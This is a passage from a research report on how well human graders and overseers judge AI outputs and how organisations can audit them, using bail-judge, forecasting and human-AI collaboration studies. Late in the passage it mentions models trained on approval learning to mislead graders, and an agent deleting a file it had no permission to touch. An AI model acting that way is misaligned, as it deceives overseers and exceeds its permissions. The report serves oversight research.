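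The groups differed more in how they used information outside the score. The low-skill judges were much harder on defendants with an out-of-state address, which wasn't a strong sign of risk. They were also more willing to release people whose reports contained warnings from court staff, although those warnings predicted misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, and less on race.

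Low-skill judges also seem to have overreacted to bad news. Sometimes a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, usually after a different judge had released them. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, with no detectable fall in misconduct among those they released. High-skill judges' release rate hardly changed, but the difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = .064).

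Angelova and colleagues conclude that high-skill judges were better at predicting misconduct, but these judges may instead have done more to prevent it. They were 9 percentage points more likely to order drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision. If these conditions prevent misconduct, the judges would have lower misconduct rates even if they were no better at choosing whom to release. Their overrides would still have done good, but a court that wanted the same results would have to copy the treatment and supervision as well as the release decisions.

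### Did the judges have other aims?

In this city, the law lets bail judges consider only what bears on the risk of misconduct, so Angelova and colleagues argue that misconduct is the right measure of how well judges do their job. A judge may knowingly release a high-risk defendant for another reason, perhaps because the defendant has children at home. Counting that as a mistake would be unfair if judges were free to weigh such reasons.

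Judges may still have had other aims, and Angelova and colleagues tested several. When they counted only violent arrests, in case judges cared more about violent crime than missed court dates, 94% of judges did worse than the algorithm. When they weighted each offence by its cost to society, 91% did worse. About a third of the judges had smaller racial disparities than the algorithm, but they tended to be the more accurate judges, which suggests that they were not giving up accuracy to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. Angelova and colleagues also grouped defendants by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, and in every group at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

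These tests make it unlikely that different priorities explain most of the result. They don't rule out aims that cut across those groups, such as keeping parents with their children, and they don't test for a judge's wish to avoid blame. Two other papers suggest that blame matters. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, possibly because judges risked less by being lenient. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct, and returned to normal afterwards.

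So some of the bad overrides may come from judges who predicted well enough but were protecting themselves. Their motive makes little difference to an audit of oversight, since the overrides did harm either way, but it does affect the remedy, because teaching judges to predict better won't remove the fear behind these overrides.

### Accepting some rejected AI outputs at random

A company with many reviewers could audit them as Angelova and colleagues audited judges. It would assign each AI output to a reviewer at random, record the verdicts, and use the outputs that lenient reviewers accepted to estimate what strict reviewers had wrongly rejected. This costs almost nothing, but it needs many reviewers and cases. Even with 62 judges and nearly 38,000 cases, the estimates for individual judges were poor. The company would also learn little about outputs that every reviewer rejects.

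A more direct approach is to accept a few rejected outputs at random and see what happens. Suppose the overseer from the start of the report, who approves 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, reviews 10,000 answers, 8,000 of them right. The overseer approves 7,200 right answers and 1,200 wrong ones, and rejects the other 1,600. An auditor who sees outcomes only for the approved answers can't calculate either of the overseer's error rates.

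If the auditor accepts a random tenth of the rejections, about 80 of those 160 answers will turn out right. Multiplying by ten gives 800 right answers among all the rejections. The false rejection rate is 800 of the 8,000 right answers, or 10%, and the false approval rate is 1,200 of the 2,000 wrong answers, or 60%. With a sample of 160, the plausible ranges are about 9% to 11% and 57% to 64%.

The company uses 80 more wrong answers, on top of the 1,200 that the overseer had already approved, and keeps 80 right answers that it would have lost. This looks like a good trade unless the overseer had rejected the most harmful answers, in which case those 80 could do more damage than 80 typical wrong answers.

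An auditor can limit the damage by accepting rejected outputs less often when a mistake would do more harm, as long as the probabilities are fixed in advance. Each accepted output then counts as one divided by its chance of acceptance. If the auditor accepts 20% of the rejections where a mistake would do little harm and 1% of those where it would do serious harm, each accepted output counts as five in the first group and a hundred in the second. But if 1,400 of the 1,600 rejections are in the first group and 200 are in the second, the auditor will accept about 280 from the first and only two from the second. The auditor can learn very little from those two outcomes about the other 198 rejections in the second group, which matter most.

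The random draw has to come after the overseer records a verdict, and the overseer shouldn't know which rejections the draw will reverse. Overseers who expect a rejected output to go through anyway may read it less carefully, or start rejecting borderline cases to see what happens.

A court could hardly release people at random after a judge has called them dangerous, so researchers rely on differences between judges. Other fields have safer options. A screening programme could offer further tests to a random sample of women whose AI flags the panel dismissed, and a software project could run rejected changes on an isolated copy of its system. For an action that can't be tried safely anywhere, such as a large payment or a change to a patient's drugs, the chance of acceptance may have to be zero, in which case reweighting can't recover the outcome.

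## Why graders do better in some cases than in others

Human verdicts predicted outcomes moderately well in some of these audits and hardly at all in others. In the table, the percentage after each correlation is the chance that the higher-graded of two random outputs is the better one.

| Who judged | What they saw | Outcome | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters in ACE | Rationale without its probability | Whether the event happened | Weeks to months | r = .07 for forecasts (52%), .40 for forecasters (63%) |
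| Forecasters in Team Dynamics | Rationale | True value of a quantity | Until summer 2025 | r = .19 for forecasts (56%), .33 for forecasters (61%) |
| AI researchers | Research proposal | Later reviewers' effectiveness score | Several months | r = .17 for AI ideas (55%), .02 for human ideas (51%) |
| AI researchers in groups of five | Two methods, results removed | Which won more benchmarks | None, results already published | Majority right on 48.9% of pairs |
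| Radiologists | Lung scan and AI alert | Specialists' second reading | Varied | Specialists backed 85.6% of rejections of AI findings |
| Screening panel | Mammogram and flags | Biopsy, if recalled | Soon after | Cancer in 22% of recalled AI-only cases, unknown in the rest |
| Physicians | Language model's reasoning and the patient's outcome | Death or readmission | None, outcome shown first | No case-by-case figure |
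| Physicians | Notes from clinic visits | Patient not feeling better | 8 days | 16% fewer diagnostic errors with AI, no clear change in patients |
| Maintainers and automated checks | Code change | Later fix | Up to 30 days | 4.5% of merged changes needed a fix, rejected ones unknown |
| Bail judges | Risk score and short report | Missed court date or new arrest | Until trial | 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm |

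The converted correlations can be compared roughly with the 48.9%, because guessing scores 50% on both. The remaining figures measure different things. The 85.6% is how often specialists and radiologists agreed. The 4.5% depends on how many faulty changes programmers and AI agents submitted and how carefully anyone reviewed them. The 90% is a share of judges, so it doesn't mean 90% of their decisions were wrong.

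Even the correlations aren't strictly comparable, because their noise ceilings differ.

### Five possible explanations

Graders with quick, clear feedback should do better because they can learn from their mistakes. Reviewers of research proposals rarely find out whether a rejected idea would have worked, and their scores predicted almost nothing. The ACE raters' results are harder to explain this way, since the raters were also forecasters in a tournament that ranked people on accuracy. But the tournament ranked them on their own forecasts, and someone can get better at forecasting without getting better at grading other people's arguments.

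Graders may also do better when they can check an object instead of weighing an argument. Radiologists can go back to the scan, and when they overruled the AI, specialists mostly agreed with them. But readers in the Nottingham pilot could also look at the mammograms, and they found far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they used it than when they worked without it.

An experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) suggests that having something to check against helps mainly when people know what to check for. The researchers asked 2,784 annotators to compare emissions figures with tables in company reports. The annotators believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted errors in some. Annotators caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught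 only 31% of the errors that required understanding the task's definitions to spot, although the definitions were on every screen.

Averaging explains part of the pattern in forecasting, where ratings were better at telling forecasters apart than single forecasts. It didn't rescue the AI researchers, whose majority vote was no better than a coin toss. Averaging over outputs reduces luck in the outcomes, while averaging over graders reduces only the errors that the graders don't share. If each grader's error has variance σ² and any two graders' errors correlate at ρ, the average of k graders has an error variance of

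σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

With ρ = .5, five graders have 60% of one grader's error variance, and no number of graders can get it below 50%.

Graders may also pay attention to the wrong features. The ACE raters rewarded length, which was unrelated to accuracy. But the Team Dynamics raters liked long rationales nearly as much, and their ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the software did. Karvetski and colleagues also found that the features the ACE raters liked tended to be the ones that went with accuracy (r = .45 across features).

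Finally, people may check more carefully when a mistake would harm them. The testers who approved 86.4% of dangerous commands in Claude Code were working on code that wasn't theirs. Bail judges have much more at stake, and most of them still did worse than a simple points system, perhaps partly because they feared blame. Offering half of Beck's annotators a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference, but the bonus was only £0.75 and only the top 10% received it.

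### Kahneman and Klein on expert intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong. Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions quickly, usually without comparing options. In 2009 the two psychologists tried to work out when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, agreed on two conditions:

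1. The environment is regular, meaning that there are stable links between cues a person could notice and what happens next.
2. The person has had long practice in it, with quick and unambiguous feedback.

A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Poker counts as regular because good play wins over many hands. Intensive-care nurses can sometimes tell that a newborn is developing an infection before the blood test shows it, because the early signs are real and the nurses have seen many sick infants. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein think that almost no information available to stock pickers or to people forecasting politics years ahead predicts the result, so experience in such work makes people more confident but not more skilled.

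Feedback can also mislead graders. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands, so he gave them the disease. Radiologists face a milder version of this problem. When they wrongly diagnose a lung clot, a clear second scan can make it look as if treatment worked.

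The bail results fit the account well. Judges never learn how the people they jail would have behaved, and people they release may come before a different judge if police arrest them again. Research proposals fit too. A model trained on thousands of past results could predict winners, which suggests that there are regularities to learn, but reviewers get little practice with known outcomes.

Kahneman and Klein's account fits forecasting only if we add another of their ideas, *fractionated expertise*, which is skill at some of a profession's tasks but not others. The correlation of .70 between seasons shows that forecasting these events is a learnable or at least lasting skill. Grading rationales may be a separate skill that few people practise with feedback. According to a review that Kahneman and Klein cite, physicians also have fractionated expertise. Good doctors may therefore still be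 poor graders of written reasoning.

Graders should do relatively well at code review, because tests give results in minutes and many bugs appear within days. The evidence can't confirm this, since nobody in those studies measured how accurately individual reviewers separated good changes from bad ones.

The account risks becoming circular, because whenever experts do badly, someone can say that the environment must have been irregular or that the experts must have had too little practice. One safeguard is to measure regularity separately, by testing how well a statistical model can predict outcomes from the same information. The ACE software's .23, against the raters' .07, suggests that the raters missed regularities, although the software, unlike the raters, was also given each forecast's probability.

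Kahneman and Klein would expect software to have an advantage here. They argue that people are good at finding strong, simple cues, but algorithms are better at detecting weak ones and using them consistently. They cite a review of 136 comparisons between experts and algorithms, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. Algorithms did better in 63, experts did better in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference.

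### When people with AI beat the better of the two alone

An overseer who knows less than the AI system has a harder job, whatever feedback they get. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

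| Comparison | Hedges' g | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In over 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an overseer does. The losses came from tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27). Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19, which could be due to chance.

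In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 69%. On photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

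Much the same pattern would appear if people simply always gave their own opinion most of the weight. They would end up fairly close to their unaided accuracy, with a small gain from the AI's advice. They would then beat the AI if they were already better than it, but not if it was far ahead. The baseline is also slightly too demanding when the person and the AI are about equally good, because it uses whichever happened to score higher in the experiment.

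The pattern has held with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, an update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the results. On average, people with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53, from 1,955 results) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, from the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone). Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Results varied widely between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular workplace.

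These experiments measured average performance, which would barely change if an overseer stopped a few disastrous errors. An overseer who stops such errors could be worth having even if they lower average accuracy.

### Confirmation bias in people who judge AI answers

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. An overseer who knows that a system is usually right starts out inclined to believe it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on people in this position. Both used hard two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right on 75% of them, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

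In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have got by always accepting the AI's original answer.

Judging by the published counts, people introduced more errors than they corrected. Each of the 192 people saw one question that the AI had got wrong, and 72 of them ended up with the right answer, so the false approval rate was about 62%. In 20 of those 72 cases, the AI itself had changed to the right answer during the conversation. The overall accuracy of 71% implies that people ended up without the right answer on about 103 of the 576 questions that the AI had got right, a false rejection rate of about 18%.

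Half of the participants first read arguments the AI had written for both answers. This made them less inclined to move towards the AI's answer, and more accurate when that answer was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Their final probabilities had worse Brier scores than the others' did.

The second experiment gave people much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each judged 48 answers from GPT-4, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. Half of the freelancers also received research suggestions written by the AI. Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them, so neither group beat the AI's 75%.

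After researching the question, participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened among those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, and suggest that people treated support for any of the AI's claims as support for its conclusion. But some wrong answers may have looked right to anyone who researched them. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to track the confidence of people who researched the same questions without seeing the AI's answer.

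Ten people researched the questions without AI and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored only 50% and 58%. With only ten people, this could be luck, but AI advice may make overseers' scores more alike by lowering the best as well as raising the worst.

### Selecting and weighting graders

An organisation that audits its graders can give more of the work to the most accurate ones. How much this helps depends on whether graders with good records continue to do well. The ACE forecasters' records held up well from season to season, with a correlation of .70. When two bail judges were compared, the one who did better in one half of their cases also did better in the other half only about 59% of the time. Matching the forecasters' correlation would take about six times as many cases, or roughly 1,800 in each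 half of a judge's record.

The best evidence for selecting graders by their track records comes from ACE, where group forecasts improved when they included only people with good records. This evidence is indirect, because ACE tested forecasters rather than graders. Confidence is a worse basis for selection than a track record. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure of his judgments even though the training school's statistics showed that they predicted almost nothing.

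Where graders have no track record, their attitudes to AI might help predict their accuracy. About 1,200 of Beck's annotators had answered a survey on AI a week or more earlier. Those more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. But four of the seven figures that counted towards accuracy were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the extra false rejections could easily outweigh the extra errors caught.

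An organisation can give weaker graders less weight instead of dropping them. Suppose graders vote on whether an output is correct, their errors are independent, and correct and incorrect outputs are equally common. A vote from a grader who is right with probability p multiplies the odds in favour of their verdict by p/(1 − p). This factor is 4 for a grader who is right 80% of the time and 1.5 for one who is right 60% of the time. Three of the weaker graders voting the same way multiply the odds by about 3.4 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), so the stronger grader should outvote all three.

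The weights can't be more reliable than the audit results they are based on. A grader who got 16 of 20 audited cases right has a measured accuracy of 80%, but their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Pulling extreme weights towards the average is safer until more outcomes are known.

An AI system can be one of the voters. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that combined medical professionals with AI models were more accurate than either professionals or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of errors. This is consistent with the losses in the meta-analysis, where a person usually saw the AI's answer and then decided how to use it.

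### Training graders and changing what they see

Audits can also provide the feedback that many jobs lack. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten had told participants the right answer after each case. A typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

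People working with AI scored higher than the better of the two alone when they got feedback (0.12) and lower when they didn't (−0.17). The estimated advantage of feedback is 0.34, with a plausible range that just includes zero. The advantage was larger (0.60) in experiments where the AI explained its answers. When people got explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). Explanations may be useful only to people who can find out which ones to believe.

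None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues therefore call for trials that randomise feedback. Learning is also harder in a real audit because feedback arrives late and partly reflects luck. A grader could still practise on a batch of old cases, learning each outcome immediately after giving a verdict, as long as the organisation later tests the grader on different cases.

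Small changes to the task can shift the balance between missed errors and wrong rejections. Some of Beck's annotators had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They missed more errors than the others but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). A company that wants overseers to stop dangerous actions should therefore make rejecting as easy as approving.

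Asking reviewers only to approve or reject can also lose information. When Karvetski and colleagues reduced the ACE raters' five-point ratings to high or low, the average correlation between two raters fell from .33 to .15. Reviewers could instead give a score, and the organisation could use the audit to choose the cut-off later.

Overseers could also record their own answer before they see the AI's. In the second confirmation bias experiment, people working alone were about as accurate as GPT-4 (73% versus 75%). If their errors had been independent, a person and the AI would have agreed on about 62% of the questions and been right on 89% of those. Errors on hard questions are rarely independent, so accuracy on the agreed questions would be lower than 89%, but reviewers could still use the disagreements to decide where to spend more time.

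## Whether accuracy on resolved questions carries over to those that never resolve

An outcome audit can test overseers only on questions that eventually resolve, but overseers also judge many AI outputs whose correctness nobody will ever establish. Whether the audit is evidence of their accuracy on those outputs depends partly on why the questions never resolve.

### Why some questions stay open

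If an AI system forecasts whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon in war before 2050, a grader can score its reasoning today, but the outcome may not be known for decades.

Other questions would resolve only if someone paid to find the answer. An AI system might condense 2,000 pages of case files into a short summary for a caseworker to approve. Someone could read all the files to check whether the summary omitted anything important, but doing this every time would defeat the purpose of the summaries. The price of finding answers can fall, though. Coding agents can now run some experiments like those people ran by hand in Si's study.

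Some questions have no outcome that everyone would accept as settling them. Suppose an AI adviser tells a city that closing its main street to cars was wise. Residents may know exactly what happened to traffic, accidents and shop takings and still disagree about whether the closure was wise. They may care about different things or disagree about what would have happened if the street had stayed open.

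A delayed outcome may also never arrive. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, notes that many historical long-range forecasts were too imprecise to score. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check if, for instance, a government agency stops reliably measuring what was forecast.

A grader's verdict on a question that resolves late or is costly to resolve is right or wrong even if nobody finds out which, but for questions like the one about the street closure, it isn't clear what being right would mean.

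### What the inference assumes

To get from an audit to a claim about unresolved questions, someone has to accept four premises:

1. The graders were accurate on the resolved questions.
2. The unresolved questions resemble the resolved ones in whatever makes grading hard.
3. The AI makes the same kinds of errors on both.
4. Neither the graders nor the AI has changed since the audit.

The argument often fails on accuracy alone, whether or not its other premises hold. The ACE ratings barely predicted which individual forecasts would do well, and groups of AI researchers did no better than chance at picking the better of two methods.

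An organisation can deal with this by auditing its own graders, measuring both kinds of error, and relying on the graders who do well. The audit makes the accuracy premise testable, but the other three premises are harder to test because they concern cases outside the audit.

### Short-term questions and long-term ones

Chatrath and colleagues had good reason to expect their test cases to resemble the cases their results would apply to, because their method assumes that both come at random from the same population. Unresolved questions are not a random sample. A few stay open largely by accident, as when a patient at a Nairobi clinic doesn't answer a follow-up call. Many more stay open because they are long-term, vague or contested, which probably also makes them harder to grade. Resolved questions tend to be short-term and concrete, because those are the ones people can score.

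The best evidence on how far accuracy carries over to longer periods comes from forecasters rather than graders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely national borders were to change, including through secession. Some forecasters specialised in the topic and the others were well-educated generalists.

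The table gives average Brier scores, with those of someone who always predicted no change for comparison.

| Years ahead | Nuclear status: specialists | Nuclear status: others | Nuclear status: no change | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 |

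On nuclear weapons, the specialists were slightly ahead after five years and still ahead after 25. On borders, they had no advantage at any point. In both cases, the short-term results correctly indicated whether the specialists would have a long-term advantage, which gives some support for extrapolating from an audit.

An auditor who looked at the nuclear forecasts after five years would have had very little evidence. Only Pakistan had gone nuclear in time to count, and the specialists had done no better than someone who always predicted no change. Even the 25-year result depends on three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance, so other long-range questions may be harder.

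Errors grew with time on both topics. For borders, most of this growth seems to reflect harder questions rather than worse judgment. More borders had changed after 25 years, and the error from always predicting no change grew almost as fast as the forecasters' error. An auditor who compares raw Brier scores over different periods could easily mistake this added difficulty for a loss of skill.

### When good forecasters don't settle the matter

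Even if skill lasts, it may not help with the questions people most want answered. In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. For the next 25 years, the proliferation specialists gave 11% and the others gave 18%. No such attack occurred, so the specialists scored better. For the next 100 years, the specialists gave 40% and the others gave 42%. As Tetlock and colleagues point out, knowing who the better forecasters are can't reduce the uncertainty about 2097 when the two groups' estimates are almost the same.

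The specialists' better score on nuclear war is also weak evidence of skill because it comes from a single run of history. If the true risk had been 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without an attack would still have been 28% (0.95^25). If an attack had occurred before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, 0.85 against 0.73.

In a more recent tournament, held in 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast the risk from threats to humanity, including AI and pandemics. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked whether accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved could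 show which group to believe. The two groups were about equally accurate, and a person's accuracy had almost no correlation with their view of the long-term risks.

That result shows that accurate forecasters hold a wide range of views about risks to the year 2100, so selecting the most accurate people doesn't narrow those views to one answer. It doesn't show that short-term accuracy fails to predict long-term accuracy, which nobody can test on those risks. The average score also obscures a large difference on AI progress, the most relevant topic. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four benchmarks, and subject experts gave 24.6%. Someone who cares about AI risk might reasonably give those four questions more weight than the ones about hydrogen prices, but four related questions are a small sample.

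The next questions from the tournament resolve in 2030, which will allow a direct test of whether people who were accurate over two or three years are also accurate over eight. An organisation could test its graders the same way by recording their verdicts now on questions that take years to resolve, even if it has to rely on faster ones in the meantime.

### Errors that are harder to spot

Graders can keep exactly the same skills and still do much worse if the AI's errors become harder to see. Suppose a grader approves 10% of obvious errors and 60% of subtle ones. If a fifth of the errors are subtle, the false approval rate is

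0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%.

If four fifths are subtle, it is

0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%.

An audit of the first set of errors would understate the false approval rate on the second set by 30 percentage points, even though the grader and the grader's habits are the same for both.

Better AI could easily cause this shift. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in every 1,000 answers, 80 of them obvious, and the grader approves 20 of the 100. A new version makes only 5 obvious errors but still makes the 20 subtle ones, and the grader approves about 12 or 13 of the 25. The organisation is better off because fewer errors get through, but the grader now stops only about half of them instead of four fifths. Anyone who assumes the old rate still applies will expect only 5 of the 25 to get through.

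Beck's annotators caught most swapped digits but under a third of the subtler errors, which required understanding the task's definitions. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers, using planted errors of varying subtlety. Most systems also caught more of the blatant errors than the subtle ones, and the strongest caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest. Subtle errors may be more common in unresolved questions than in resolved ones, because an error that shows up quickly and plainly tends to resolve the question.

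An auditor can partly allow for this by reporting a separate rate for each kind of error. If the grader's two rates carry over to unresolved questions, the overall rate must lie between 10% and 60% whatever the mix of errors, and a rough estimate of the mix narrows that range. The auditor has to classify the errors without looking at which ones the grader caught, because the rates would be circular if errors were labelled subtle just for being missed.

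An audit can't show how well graders catch kinds of errors it never included. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that AI systems make errors in patterns that people don't detect by reviewing outputs alone. For example, an agent might reach a plausible result after deleting a file it had no permission to touch, and a grader who sees only the result couldn't tell. An audit of finished answers wouldn't measure how often graders catch that kind of error.

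### Graders change too

Reviewers may pay less attention as AI systems produce more for them to review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code while people wrote fewer review comments per line. Comments are a crude measure of attention, and some projects may have moved checks to software. But Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library were then worse at reading and debugging code. If reviewers' skills suffer in the same way, an audit from two years ago would overstate their current accuracy.

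Graders also tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. So a more accurate AI system could raise its graders' false approval rate even if the remaining errors were no subtler than before. Adding more graders may not help much, because *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that people who see a similar rate of rare cases can all become biased in the same direction, so their errors don't cancel out. Its field experiment varied how often rare cases appeared among the items that gave people feedback, but not in the real work. Even when an organisation can't control how often rare cases come up in the real work, it has some control over how often they appear in the feedback items.

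The audit itself can lead graders to treat the two sets of questions differently. Bodkin and colleagues cite evidence that people check automated advice more carefully when they feel accountable for the decision. A grader who knows that a forecast will resolve next month may expect mistakes to be discovered, and may take less care over a question that will never resolve. Hiding from graders which cases the auditor will score helps only if they can't guess, and it is usually obvious that a question about 2097 won't resolve in time to be scored.

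### Audits of models that have gone

The AI side of the comparison changes faster. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists the models customers can still use, shows that the four models the company retired between June and November 2026 lasted 12 to 14 months from the dates in their names. Anthropic also released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026, about one every two months, judging by the earliest retirement dates listed for current models. OpenAI will shut down its August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. Some models last longer. A 2024 version of GPT-4o will have been available for well over two years when it shuts down in January 2027.

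If a new version appears every two months, a 30-day audit of code fixes can keep up, but a screening programme that waits two years to see which women develop cancer probably can't, because about a dozen versions would appear before the outcomes did. The research-idea study had the same problem on a shorter timescale. Its AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired in October 2025, the same year that the results of trying them out appeared.

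New models may also differ from old ones in how convincing their mistakes are. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training a model on graders' approval can raise that approval without making its answers much more correct. Graders who could tell a model's good answers from its bad ones before such training may therefore be less able to do so afterwards.

An old audit still has some value after the model is replaced, because it measured the graders, and many of them will still be doing the job. An organisation can test whether the graders have changed by mixing saved outputs from the old model, whose outcomes are known, into their current work. If the graders miss more of the old errors than they used to, they have changed. If they catch as many as before, any new problem must come from the new model or from the questions it gets. The organisation has to save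 the outputs in advance, because it can't get new ones from a retired model. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for ongoing and comparative studies, though it has promised to preserve the models and hopes to make them available again.

### What a poor audit should do to trust

If a group of graders does badly on resolved questions, some people would trust it less on all questions, including those that will never resolve. The same graders are reading the same sort of text in both cases, and they probably like the same things about it. Graders also work under better conditions on resolved questions, since they get at least some feedback and know that someone may check. A group that does badly under those conditions would need some special reason to do better on vaguer questions with no feedback.

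Others would say that the audit measured the wrong thing. Luck plays a large part in whether a single forecast comes true, so even excellent judges of reasoning will make assessments that correlate only weakly with events. Assessing an argument means noticing a false claim or a step that doesn't follow, and a person can be good at that without being able to predict what North Korea will do next. Judging values has even less to do with prediction, so a forecasting test would be a poor way to choose people to decide a question of fairness.

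The disagreement is over the ratio between how likely a poor audit is for graders who judge unresolved questions badly and how likely it is for graders who judge them well. Suppose someone is 60% confident that the graders judge these questions well. If the ratio is two, a poor audit should lower that confidence to 43%. If the ratio is one, the confidence should stay at 60%. Tetlock and colleagues describe a similar dispute over forecasters' track records, in which one side answers that giving a record no weight requires certainty that past performance no longer has any bearing on future performance. The same argument applies to bad records, so the ratio is very unlikely to be exactly one.

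If graders do poorly on resolved questions, whether to trust them less on questions that never resolve depends on why they failed. Luck in the outcomes is no reason to trust them less, so a fair audit would compare their results with the noise ceiling before calling them poor. Bad reading habits, however, may carry over. Karvetski and colleagues found that both sets of raters preferred longer text, and there is no obvious reason why that preference would disappear when the text is an AI system's analysis of a foreign-policy dilemma that no event will settle.

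So a poor audit should lower trust in graders' verdicts on late and costly questions, at least where they are judging the same sort of text. The objection about values is stronger, but it applies less widely than it seems to, because most disputed questions are partly factual. An overseer who approves the AI adviser's verdict on the street closure accepts both a claim about what would have happened to the shops if cars had stayed and a view about how much the shops matter compared with the accidents. Graders who are bad at judging factual claims of this kind will be bad at it here too. If the city asked them to score the factual claim and the value judgment separately, it could discount the first score and still use the second.

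## Ways to test graders when no outcome will come

An organisation that can't wait for outcomes can still test its graders by giving them cases with known answers, looking for early signs of the outcome, comparing graders with one another, or rechecking old verdicts with better tools. These methods can support the assumptions needed to apply an audit's results to unresolved questions, but each misses some kind of error. Where outcomes do exist, accepting a few randomly chosen rejected outputs gives better evidence.

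### Planted errors

An auditor can put faults into sound outputs, mix those outputs into a grader's normal work, and count how many of the faults the grader catches. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes how researchers prepared such a test for trainee doctors. They chose five old papers that the trainees were unlikely to have read, got permission from the journal and the authors, and put ten errors into each paper by breaking published guidelines for reporting research.

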